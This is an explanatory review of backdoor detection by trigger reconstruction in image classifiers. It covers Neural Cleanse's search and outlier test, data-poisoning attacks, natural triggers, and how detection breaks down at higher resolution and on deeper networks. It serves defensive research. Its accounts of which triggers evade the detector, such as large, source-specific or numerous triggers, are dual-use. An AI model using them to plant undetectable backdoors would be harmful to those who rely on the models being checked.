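# Scaling backdoor trigger detection to larger inputs and other network architectures

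## How is a backdoor trigger reconstructed from a trained classifier?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. The network behaves normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer an attacker chose in advance. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained a classifier to sort small photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. They stamped a 4×4-pixel white square into the bottom right corner of some training images and relabelled those images as one class. The resulting model put 97.4 per cent of stamped test signs into that class. It classified 96.5 per cent of unstamped signs correctly, compared with 96.8 per cent for a model trained the same way without the backdoor.

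The target label is the class that the trigger causes the classifier to predict. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the classifier assigns to that label. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, exclude images that already belong to the target label when they compute this rate. Otherwise, a trigger with no effect would score about 10 per cent on a balanced test set of ten classes.

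The attack is practical because nobody will notice a loss of a third of a percentage point in accuracy. Suppose a company lacks the hardware to train its own model and pays a contractor to do it. The company can measure the delivered model's accuracy on its own images, as Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, but a backdoored model passes that check. An attacker who runs the training can alter the images, the labels and even the loss function, as Guo and colleagues point out. Somebody who downloads a pretrained network from a public repository is in much the same position as the company. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) also assume that a third party develops the model and the buyer has to decide whether to trust it, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA.

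The inspector has the model, including its weights, and some correctly labelled clean images, but the attacker keeps the training data. The inspector does not know what the trigger looks like, which class it makes the model predict, or whether there is a trigger at all.

Trigger reconstruction uses optimisation to try to recover the trigger from those two things. Many papers call it trigger inversion, and use "trojaned" to mean backdoored. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Wang and colleagues with the first method of this kind and lists later methods that run faster or handle several triggers at once. Reese and colleagues report that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's competitions, particularly once the models became larger, but they consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

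### One search per class

Wang and colleagues started from a geometric view of classifiers, which divide the space of possible images into regions, one per class. Moving every stop sign and speed limit sign into the region for "yield" normally takes a large change to each picture. If "yield" is the target label of a backdoor, adding the sixteen-pixel white square is enough. The smallest change that moves all images into the target label's region therefore cannot be larger than the trigger, which the attacker keeps small to avoid notice. This limit does not apply to the other 42 classes.

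To search for the smallest change, they needed a formula for stamping a pattern onto an image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

Here x is the clean image and x′ is the stamped one. The pattern p is a colour image the same size as x. The mask m holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, shared by all the colour channels. Where m is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. A value of 0.5 mixes the two equally, so a pixel of brightness 0.2 under a pattern of brightness 1.0 becomes 0.6. Attackers at the time used only masks of zeros and ones. Wang and colleagues allowed values in between because gradient descent makes small adjustments, which a mask limited to 0 and 1 doesn't allow.

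For a class t, the search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this sum over the clean images:

loss(f(x′), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is the classification loss. Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model f assigns to class t for the stamped image, which falls towards zero as that probability approaches one. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, the norm is the number of replaced pixels, so the white square has a norm of 16. Increasing the weight λ shifts the search from triggers that work nearly always towards triggers that are compact. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the recovered trigger moved more than 99 per cent of the clean images into class t. This also makes the norms of different classes comparable, since their triggers have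 roughly the same success rate.

The search uses no images containing the real trigger, and the network's weights stay fixed. At each step, the computer calculates how the sum changes with each value of m and p, then adjusts those values slightly to lower it. It repeats this until the sum stops falling. For a traffic-sign image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, there are 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values to find, or 4,096 in total. At 224 by 224 pixels, the total is 200,704.

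The inspector does not know the target label, so the search has to run once for every class, and the computation grows with the number of classes. For the traffic signs, this produces 43 masks and 43 norms.

### The outlier test

Every class yields a mask, even in a clean model, because a large enough patch can change an image's predicted class to almost any other. Recovering a trigger therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The evidence is the trigger's size relative to those recovered for the other classes, which Neural Cleanse converts into a score called the anomaly index.

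For example, the ten searches on a ten-class model might end with mask norms of 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median norm is 97.5, and the distances from it range from 2.5 to 77.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 12.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 18.5; this constant makes the result match the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask is 77.5 from the median, so its anomaly index is 77.5 divided by 18.5, or about 4.2. Wang and colleagues flag any class whose norm is below the median and whose index is above 2, so the inspector reports a backdoor and identifies this class as its target label.

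If the smallest norm were 75 instead of 20, the median and the median absolute deviation would stay the same, but the distance from the median would shrink to 22.5 and the index would drop to about 1.2. The inspector would pass the model as clean, even though the backdoor is still there and the search may have recovered its trigger exactly. With these nine other classes, the test flags a mask only if its norm is below about 60.

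The test uses medians instead of the more familiar mean and standard deviation because a large outlier inflates the standard deviation, which makes the outlier harder to detect. In the first example, the norm of 20 is only about 2.7 ordinary standard deviations below the mean. The median version also tolerates more than one outlier. If the norms 80, 85 and 90 also fell to 20, making four of the ten classes backdoored, the index would still be about 2.6. A fifth backdoored class would lower it to about 0.7, because half of the classes would then be abnormal and there would be no normal majority to compare them with. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are free of backdoors.

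The original method treats an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95 per cent that the value is an outlier. This interpretation suits a single value better than a whole list. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a model with 1,283 classes would produce about 29 such classes by chance. Real mask norms do not follow a normal distribution closely, and the clean model of that size in the original tests stayed under the threshold. In the backdoored version, however, the test flagged the correct class and 23 classes that were not backdoor targets.

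### The original tests

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. They made four of them with BadNets, a 2017 poisoning attack that stamps a trigger on training images and relabels them, as in the traffic-sign example. Each trigger was a white square covering roughly 1 per cent of the image. The other two models were face recognisers backdoored with the Trojan Attack and supplied by its inventors. This attack needs no access to the training set, because the attacker designs a trigger to activate particular neurons and then retrains the model to link those neurons to the target label. Its two triggers, a square and a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covered 7 per cent of the image.

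| Model | Image size | Classes | Network | Mask norm, planted and recovered | Overlap of trigger neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 28 × 28 × 1 | 10 | 2 convolutional, 2 dense layers | 16 and 12.0 | 0.807 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 32 × 32 × 3 | 43 | 6 convolutional, 2 dense | 16 and 14.7 | 0.892 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 55 × 47 × 3 | 1,283 | 4 convolutional, 1 merging, 1 dense | 25 and 22.8 | 0.583 |
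| Faces (PubFig) | 224 × 224 × 3 | 65 | 13 convolutional, 3 dense | 576 and 171.1 | 0.775 |
| Faces (VGG Face), Trojan square | 224 × 224 × 3 | 2,622 | 13 convolutional, 3 dense | 3,481 and 311.2 | 0.104 |
| Faces (VGG Face), Trojan watermark | 224 × 224 × 3 | 2,622 | 13 convolutional, 3 dense | 3,598 and 574.2 | 0.117 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean counterpart stayed below 2. Wang and colleagues give exact figures only for YouTube Face and show the other values in a bar chart. The YouTube Face model's index was 3.91 with the full scan and 3.92 with a shortcut that abandons most classes early.

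Half of these models took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have an input dimension of 150,528, compared with 784 for the digits. Neural Cleanse therefore worked on more than tiny images. However, the large models lacked variety, since all three recognise faces and share one 16-layer design, and later studies reported failures on deeper networks. The trial also covered only eleven distinct networks, because the two Trojan models have the same clean original. It was a good first result in 2019, but it does not show how well the method works on current models.

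The main runs gave the defender an advantage by drawing the clean images for the search from the training set, which the defender is not supposed to have. Wang and colleagues repeated the scans with half of the test images instead, and backdoored models again scored above 3 and clean ones below 2. The PubFig scan used 325 images for 65 people, so the method does not need many clean images.

They could still detect the trigger in the four BadNets tasks when it was a square of randomly coloured pixels, but not when it was too large. When they enlarged the white square on the traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, its mask norm could no longer be distinguished from those of the other classes, much like the norm of 75 in the worked example. They could detect triggers covering up to 18 per cent of the image in the model with ten digits, and up to 39 per cent in the one with 1,283 faces. They attribute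 this difference to the clean classes having larger masks when there are more classes, which allows a larger trigger to still have an unusually small mask.

On the traffic signs, the test became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own trigger, a lower limit than the use of medians would suggest. When nine triggers in different places all led to the same class, one scan found only one of them. A backdoor that acts only on images of certain source classes would be hard for the standard search to find, because that search looks for a pattern that works on every image. The remedy is to search every pair of source and target classes, which worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on the digits with a single planted pair. These restrictions are serious in practice. Reese and colleagues write that IARPA's evaluators often used triggers that work on only one source class, and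 NIST notes that reconstruction methods generally assume a fixed pattern, an assumption that does not hold for newer attacks.

### The right model with the wrong trigger

The last two columns of the table relate to the difference between detection accuracy and reconstruction fidelity, which papers often confuse. Detection accuracy is how well a method separates backdoored models from clean ones, while reconstruction fidelity is how closely the recovered trigger matches the real one in position, shape and effect. The outlier test uses only norms, so any small enough mask will reveal that the model is backdoored, even if it looks nothing like the attacker's.

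In the original tests, the trigger recovered from the BadNets models sat in the right corner and looked roughly like the white square, although for PubFig its norm was less than a third of the original's. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences: the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape, and the penalty on the mask removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. In the two Trojan models, the recovered trigger appeared elsewhere in the image and did not resemble the real one. Wang and colleagues describe both recovered triggers as at least ten times smaller than the originals, which is true of the square, but by their own norms the watermark shrank by a factor of about six. The detector still flagged both models, and every recovered trigger had an attack success rate above 97.5 per cent, so neither detection nor a high success rate shows that a recovered trigger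 matches the real one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the recovered trigger relied on the same neurons as the planted one. For each model, they took the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most to each trigger, then divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. A value of 1 would mean identical sets. The BadNets models scored between 0.58 and 0.89, and the Trojan models scored close to 0.1. The Trojan Attack had evidently made its models respond to patterns other than the intended trigger, and the search found the smallest one that worked.

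A wrong trigger is as useful as the right one for deciding to reject a model, but it can mislead someone trying to repair it. In the Trojan square model, Wang and colleagues switched off the neurons that the recovered trigger excited, which made up 30 per cent of the layer. The recovered trigger's success rate dropped to 10.1 per cent, but the real trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. Anyone who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it nearly complete. Retraining the model on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered trigger worked much better, cutting the real trigger's success rate to 3.7 per cent. However, retraining on clean images alone cut it to 10.9 per cent, so most of that improvement did not depend on the recovered trigger.

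Detection can also fail when reconstruction succeeds. In the traffic-sign models with too many backdoored classes, the search recovered a trigger for every backdoored class, and these triggers all had smaller norms than those reconstructed for clean classes, but the outlier test failed.

### Natural triggers and the scoring of detectors

A small mask can also come from a natural trigger, a small pattern that pushes many inputs into one class of a model that nobody has backdoored. Natural triggers are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to fool a clean network. Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoor triggers, which work on arbitrary images, from adversarial changes, which fit one image and fail on others. The distinction is less clear in practice, since some universal perturbations fool a clean model on many images. If the norm of 20 in the worked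 example came from a natural trigger, the anomaly index would still be 4.2 and the inspector would reject a clean model.

IARPA's evaluators tested how strong such patterns can be on traffic-sign models with images of 256 by 256 pixels, according to Reese and colleagues. They optimised patches against both clean and backdoored models, with five random starts for each attack. A patch of 48 by 48 pixels in the background, 3.5 per cent of the image, reliably redirected the models whether or not they had a backdoor, apparently because the network treated the patch as the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, the form that the planted triggers had, were much less reliable. Some of those that worked on backdoored models were rediscoveries of the planted trigger. Excluding these, no small patch exceeded a success rate of 80 per cent, whereas the planted triggers almost always reached 100.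 In one rediscovery, a patch on the sign reproduced the effect of a trigger that was actually a colour filter, so again the patch matched the trigger's behaviour but not its appearance.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers are real but weaker than planted ones, and that they did not distort the programme's scores. This difference in strength helps a detector that requires a high success rate from a small patch. The difference may be smaller in other models, because many of these had gone through adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to such patterns. In an earlier round without adversarial training, natural triggers caused a substantial number of false alarms. NIST also cites a theoretical result by Khaddaj and colleagues that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without a further assumption about the attack. Neural Cleanse assumes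 that the planted trigger is far smaller than any natural one.

Researchers who compare detectors over many models count both false alarms and misses, and they usually summarize the results with the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two backdoored models have anomaly indices of 4.2 and 1.2, and two clean ones have 0.9 and 1.5. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 2, the same detector catches one backdoor, misses the other and raises no false alarm. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it fair for comparing methods, but it is less informative for someone judging a single model and does not measure fidelity.

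IARPA's competitions first used a different measure, cross-entropy, which applies the same formula as the search to the detector's stated probability that a model has a backdoor. The penalty grows steeply as a wrong answer becomes more confident, even though the verdict is the same. If a detector gives a clean model a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.9; at 0.99 it is 4.6, and at exactly 1 it is infinite. Reese and colleagues recall that teams spent much of their time calibrating and clipping their probabilities, and the organisers eventually made AUC the main measure. Neural Cleanse would have had an AUC of 1 on the 2019 models, since every backdoored network scored above every clean one, but that figure would be based on only thirty pairs. IARPA's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

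## Are triggers reconstructed less accurately from larger images?

In Wang and colleagues' trials, the search recovered much less of the trigger from large images than from small ones. For the digits, traffic signs and YouTube faces, which were 55 by 47 pixels or smaller, the recovered mask had between 75 and 92 per cent of the planted trigger's norm. For the three models that took images of 224 by 224 pixels, it had between 9 and 30 per cent. Image size may not be the cause, because the large-image models also had larger planted triggers and deeper networks, and two of the three were backdoored with a different attack. The trigger recovered from the third, PubFig, was too small but activated largely the same neurons as the planted one.

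Larger images could affect the search in three ways. They add variables to optimise, make more natural triggers possible, and increase the penalty on the mask's size unless the weight λ is lowered.

### More variables

Increasing the image size from 32 by 32 pixels to 224 by 224 multiplies the number of mask and pattern values by 49. Each step of the search takes more computation because the network has more pixels to process. The number of steps need not grow 49-fold, since one backward pass gives the gradient for every value at once. The extra values harm the search only if they create more poor solutions where it can get stuck.

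An artificial example isolates the effect of the number of pixels. Adding a first layer that averages each block of 7 by 7 pixels lets a classifier for 32 by 32 images accept images of 224 by 224. If each pixel of the test images becomes a 7 by 7 block of one colour, the classifier gives the same answers as before, but the search has 49 times as many values to find. If those values start equal within each block, they stay equal, because all 49 pixels of a block have the same effect on the output. With λ divided by 49 and the step size multiplied by 49, the search follows the same path as on the small image and ends with the same trigger, enlarged.

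So more variables don't necessarily make the reconstruction worse. But a real network for large images also responds to detail inside those blocks, such as fine texture, and the search can exploit that detail.

### The size penalty

The mask's norm is a sum over pixels, so it grows with the image, while the classification loss does not. If every mask value is 0.5, the norm is 512 on a 32 by 32 image and 25,088 on a 224 by 224 image. With λ at 0.01, the penalty is about 5 on the small image and 251 on the large one. The cross-entropy of a model that gives ten classes equal probability is 2.3 at either size. So on the large image, the search would shrink the mask long before it found a pattern that works.

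The same thing happens with individual pixels. Suppose that covering one pixel of the small image lowers the classification loss by 0.05 and adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the search keeps that pixel. In the averaging example, the same area of the larger image has 49 pixels. Covering each one lowers the loss by about 0.001 but still adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the search would remove all of them.

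How to correct λ depends on whether the trigger grows with the image. The next illustration compares a trigger that stays at 4 by 4 pixels with one that always covers the same fraction of the image.

| | Small image, 32 × 32 | Large image, same pixel size | Large image, same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 | 28 × 28 |
| Share of the image | 1.6% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Mask norm | 16 | 16 | 784 |
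| Penalty with λ = 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 7.84 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.01 ÷ 49 | – | 0.003 | 0.16 |

Dividing λ by 49, which is the same as averaging the mask instead of summing it, restores the balance for the trigger that keeps its share of the image. For the 4 by 4 trigger, it makes the penalty too weak: a hundred surplus pixels would add only 0.02 to the total, so the penalty would do little to remove them. Leaving λ unchanged suits the finished 4 by 4 mask, but the search still has to reach that mask from a starting mask with 49 times the penalty. The inspector cannot know which correction is right without knowing the trigger's size.

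Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search, so a bad starting value wastes steps but need not ruin the result. An implementation with a fixed λ needs retuning. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, tuned Neural Cleanse separately for CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, in a thousand classes). The best λ was 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00001 on ImageNet, a ratio of 2,000. They tuned for repairing models, not for detecting backdoors, and 0.02 was the largest value they tried, so the ratio does not measure the effect of image size. It is still a good reason not to reuse a setting from small images on larger ones. The tuned number of search steps per class only doubled, from 100 to 200.

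The outlier test that follows the search gives the same result if every norm is multiplied by the same factor. If all ten norms in the earlier worked example grew 49-fold, the anomaly index would still be 4.2. If the nine clean classes' norms grew with the image but the planted trigger's norm stayed at 20, the index would rise to 5.2. A trigger of fixed pixel size is therefore easier to flag on a large image, provided the search finds it.

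### Universal perturbations and natural triggers

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern of small changes that makes a clean network misclassify almost any image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard form, in which no pixel may change by more than a small fixed amount and the attacker doesn't choose the resulting class. A natural trigger, by contrast, has a target class and can change a few pixels completely.

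If the attacker picks a target class t, finding a universal perturbation v means minimising this over many images:

loss(f(x + v), t), with every value of v between −ε and ε

This is the classification loss from Neural Cleanse with a different limit on size. The perturbation can change every pixel slightly, whereas Neural Cleanse favors changing few pixels but allows large changes to them. Because the loss doesn't depend on how the model came to respond to a pattern, both a planted trigger and a pattern that imitates the ordinary features of class t can bring it close to zero, and the search may stop at either.

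Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse could produce a successful trigger for any class on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including classes without a backdoor. In their CIFAR-10 example, the recovered trigger looked like an airplane, and the model classified images stamped with it as airplanes. They give example images but no count of how often this happened, though they report that the search often ended in a generic pattern that barely resembled the real trigger.

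A natural trigger defeats the outlier test only if it is about as small as a planted one. In a clean ImageNet model with the 16-layer VGG design, Tao and colleagues found that a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, 0.9 per cent of the image, moved 93.8 per cent of the 50,000 validation images into one class. The planted trigger they compared it with, from another ImageNet model, covered 4.6 per cent, so a test based on size would rate the clean model as more suspicious.

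A patch of 22 by 22 pixels would cover almost half of a CIFAR-10 image, but on the larger image it covers only about the same share as a 3 by 3 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can choose 1,452 colour values in the larger patch and 27 in the smaller one. The larger patch can hold an enlarged copy of every pattern that fits in the smaller one, as well as many finer patterns, so a larger image offers at least as many possible triggers at a given share of its area. The smallest natural trigger still need not cover a smaller share of the larger image, because a different network processes that image.

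The measurements do not show a clear increase either. Tao and colleagues searched 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for natural patches no larger than the planted triggers of the corresponding attack. The best patches had success rates of 76 to 96 per cent, with an average of 88 per cent. They describe the results for 20 clean ImageNet networks as similar, but give them only as graphs.

The small natural patches in IARPA's tests were weaker than the 22 by 22 ImageNet patch, although the traffic-sign images were slightly larger, so pixel count cannot explain the difference. The adversarial training of many IARPA models may account for part of it. When Tao and colleagues searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks, they found small patches with success rates above 70 per cent in those with milder training. The patch exceeded their size limit only in the network with the strongest adversarial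 training, which classified 56 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 76 per cent for a normal network.

One study attributes natural triggers mainly to the dataset. In most cases, patterns optimised on three networks worked more than 70 per cent of the time on other networks trained on the same images. If that is right, comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet changes the natural triggers as well as the resolution.

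### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

To tell natural triggers from planted ones, Lukas and Kerschbaum use a second model. They copy the suspect network and fine-tune the copy on trusted images, in a way that should remove a backdoor while keeping the weights close to the original. The two networks are then so similar that most natural triggers should fool both, but a planted trigger should fool only the original. For each class t, the search looks for a trigger T that minimises

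loss(f(x ⊕ T), t) + loss(g(x ⊕ T), y)

where f is the suspect model, g is the repaired copy, y is the correct label, and ⊕ means stamping the trigger onto the image. To make this sum small, the trigger has to move images into class t in the suspect model and leave the copy's answers correct. The airplane pattern fails, because the copy would also classify the images as airplanes.

The score is the trigger's success rate in the suspect model minus its success rate in the copy. For instance, a natural trigger that works on 99 per cent of images in one and 95 per cent in the other scores 0.04, while a planted trigger with rates of 99 and 3 per cent scores 0.96. The highest score over all classes is the model's score. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts the copy's accuracy on the correct labels instead, which would give a perfect planted trigger a score near zero. That looks like a slip, since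 the paper also describes the score as a difference in success rates.)

This calibrated search doesn't penalize trigger size, so it has no penalty weight λ to retune for larger images. A score of 0.96 also means the same thing at every resolution. However, the search can miss a backdoor if the repair leaves it in the copy, because the planted trigger then fools both models and looks like a natural one.

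Lukas and Kerschbaum compared the calibrated search with Neural Cleanse on patch triggers, varying the number of poisoned training images. They used the BadNets attack and a version of it that leaves the training labels correct. The calibrated search had the higher AUC at every setting on both datasets. They plot Neural Cleanse's AUCs without giving numerical values, so the size of the gain is harder to state.

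The calibrated method was far from perfect on small images. With 5 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, the backdoor worked 69 per cent of the time and the detector's AUC was 0.56, barely better than chance. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 99 per cent of the time and the AUC rose to 0.80, meaning the detector put one pair in five in the wrong order. On ImageNet, a BadNets backdoor made with 4,000 poisoned images worked 93 per cent of the time, and the detector's AUC was 0.96.

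### Why comparisons across datasets do not settle the question

Lukas and Kerschbaum also ran the calibrated search against six attacks on each dataset, always using the same 18-layer network design, ResNet-18. The patch covered just under 1 per cent of the image on both datasets (3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet).

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack success rate | CIFAR-10: AUC | ImageNet: attack success rate | ImageNet: AUC |
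|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Patch, partly hidden in training | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Faint picture over the whole image, partly hidden in training | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| Adversarial noise | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| Warping of the image | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

For four of the six attacks, detection was much better on the larger images. Adversarial noise was the main exception, and warping was hard to detect at both image sizes. If input dimension were the main obstacle, one would expect detection to be worse on the larger images.

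However, the experiments differed in much more than resolution. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and about 25 times as many training images. Lukas and Kerschbaum trained the CIFAR-10 models from scratch for 120 epochs, or passes through the data, but added the ImageNet backdoors to networks that were already trained, using 10 epochs of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that backdoors in large models trained from scratch may behave differently. The attacker poisoned 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 for the BadNets row and about 0.3 per cent of ImageNet. The number of trusted images was set as a percentage of the training set, so the ImageNet defender had far more of them for repairing the copy. The ImageNet AUCs also come from very few models, three per setting in the main comparison, with three repetitions. If three backdoored models were compared with three clean ones, the AUC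 in each repetition was based on only nine pairs.

Lukas and Kerschbaum make the most direct claim about fidelity in the same paper. They found that on larger models, both Neural Cleanse and the calibrated search detected backdoors but often failed to recover the exact trigger. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor but could recover the trigger accurately when it found one. This agrees with the shrinking masks in the original trials. However, the evidence is indirect, because they judged the triggers by whether the triggers helped to repair the model and do not report how closely the pixels matched. Their larger models also differ from the smaller ones in more than input size.

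Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, argue that high resolution and large models make existing detectors concentrate on the wrong features. In their face-recognition example, Neural Cleanse tended to reconstruct a face instead of the trigger. They suggest that a model trained to recognise the actor Hugh Jackman responds more readily to his features than to a trigger on somebody else's face, so a search for a trigger for his class moves towards those features. This is plausible, but the same failure occurred with the airplane on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 by 32 pixels. Sun and colleagues test on digits, traffic signs and faces, so their images differ in content as well as size. Wang and colleagues recovered a roughly correct trigger from a face model with 224 by 224 inputs, so the failure is not inevitable at that resolution.

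Research on removing backdoors has the same problem. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) tests whether its method extends to "larger image sizes" by switching to ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet, and concludes that the results closely match those on three other datasets. That holds for some attacks, but the BadNets trigger's median success rate after repair was between 63 and 92 per cent on ImageNette and at most 16 per cent on the other datasets. The comparison does not show whether the larger images were responsible, because the photographs and classes also changed, and the repair largely removed other attacks on the same ImageNette images.

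A proper test would change the resolution of the same photographs and keep the network, the trigger and the task fixed. No such experiment seems to have been published, even in 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Researchers could train one network design on the same photographs at 32, 64, 128 and 224 pixels, once with a trigger of constant pixel size and once with a trigger that covers a constant share of the image, and retune λ each time. The averaging layer described above would serve as a control, since it adds variables without adding detail. If reconstruction got worse at 224 pixels with the real photographs but not with the control, the cause would be the extra detail or the way the network uses it, rather than the number of variables.

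### A bound on detectability

A team at Indiana University that took part in IARPA's programme derived a theoretical bound that does not include image size. The team compares two probability distributions over inputs and outputs, one for the normal task and one for the task that the backdoored model has learnt, including the triggered inputs. The distance d between them is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. According to the team, this distance determines how detectable the backdoor is, and a smaller distance makes detection harder.

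Four quantities control the distance:

- Pr(B) is the probability that a normal input belongs to the set B of inputs on which the trigger would work.
- κ is the probability of the inputs in B divided by the probability of their triggered versions, both in normal data. It is large if the trigger almost never occurs naturally.
- β is the weight of the triggered inputs in the backdoor distribution, relative to the normal probability of the inputs in B.
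- Δ measures how much the outputs on triggered inputs differ between the two distributions.

When κβ is at least 1, the distance lies within these limits:

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ) · Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B)

Z equals 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β · Pr(B) and rescales the backdoor distribution so that its probabilities add up to one. For example, suppose β is 0.01, κ is 200 and Δ is 0.9. If a trigger works on every image, Pr(B) is 1, Z is 1.005, and d lies between 0.00945 and 0.00995. If the trigger works on only one of ten equally common classes, Pr(B) is 0.1 and both limits fall to about a tenth as much. This fits the difficulty detectors have with triggers that work on only one source class.

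Image size could still change the distance by changing one of the four quantities. A specific 3 by 3 pixel pattern might occur by chance in normal photographs, but a detailed 21 by 21 pattern almost certainly won't, so κ may be higher for larger images. This effect would be small because (1 − Δ)/κ is already close to zero for most artificial triggers. The analysis also extends to imperfect backdoors, where Pr(B) rises if slightly altered triggers also work, and β rises if the backdoor changes the model's answers on clean images. Both might differ between networks for small and large images, but the theory does not predict in which direction.

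Otherwise, image size can matter only by affecting how difficult the search is. The bound compares distributions, so it doesn't cover whether gradient descent will find the trigger with a limited set of clean images. A search that ends at a natural trigger or starts with the wrong λ can miss even a backdoor with a large distance from the normal task.

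## Does the network's architecture change what is reconstructed?

The search follows gradients through the network to change pixels, so two networks trained on the same poisoned images can yield different triggers. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) ran Neural Cleanse on four networks deeper than any that Wang and colleagues had used, but on images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

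They trained one clean and one backdoored model of each network on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner for CIFAR-10 and a white triangle in the bottom left for GTSRB. Each covered 3.5 per cent of the image, about 36 pixels, and worked on images of every class, so Neural Cleanse should have worked on them. The backdoors succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time and changed the accuracy on clean images by less than 0.6 percentage points.

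| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Both models judged correctly | Both flagged as backdoored |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Both passed as clean | Both flagged as backdoored |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Both passed as clean | Both passed as clean |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Both passed as clean | Both passed as clean |

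Neural Cleanse detected three of the eight backdoors and wrongly flagged two of the eight clean models. It correctly distinguished the clean model from the backdoored one only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. Qiu and colleagues still rate it the most robust of the three detectors they tested.

The number of parameters does not explain the failures, because ResNeXt152 has the fewest and failed on both datasets. The remaining explanations are depth and design, which the experiment cannot separate because it tests each design at only one depth. VGG19 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet101 adds each block's output to its input, Inceptionv4 runs filters of several sizes side by side, and ResNeXt152 splits its residual blocks into parallel paths. Training ResNets of 18, 34 and 101 layers on the same poisoned images would have been more informative.

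Neural Cleanse flagged the backdoored ResNet101 on the traffic signs, so Qiu and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that it always passes deep backdoored networks as clean. It also flagged the clean ResNet101, which has no planted trigger. The number of classes may explain that false alarm. If mask norms followed a normal distribution, about one class in a clean 43-class model would fall below the threshold by chance, compared with about 0.2 in a ten-class model. Both false alarms occurred on the traffic signs, but the clean Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152 models also had 43 classes and passed.

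The outlier test cannot work on any architecture when the model has two classes. Suppose the mask norms are 20 and 100. The median is 60, both norms lie 40 away from it, and the anomaly index is 40 / (1.4826 × 40), or 0.67. Qiu and colleagues prove that any two unequal norms give the same value, so Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model as backdoored.

### Triggers that resemble the target class

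As the networks got deeper, the recovered trigger looked less like the white square or triangle and more like the target class. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deep networks extract more abstract features, which makes the reconstruction harder. They do not test this explanation, and nobody else seems to have published a replication of their depth comparison.

There is earlier evidence that this failure doesn't require a very deep network. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a VGG19 model for CIFAR-10, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60 per cent of runs and a pattern that probably represents a wing in the other 40 per cent. Only the random starting point of the search differed between runs.

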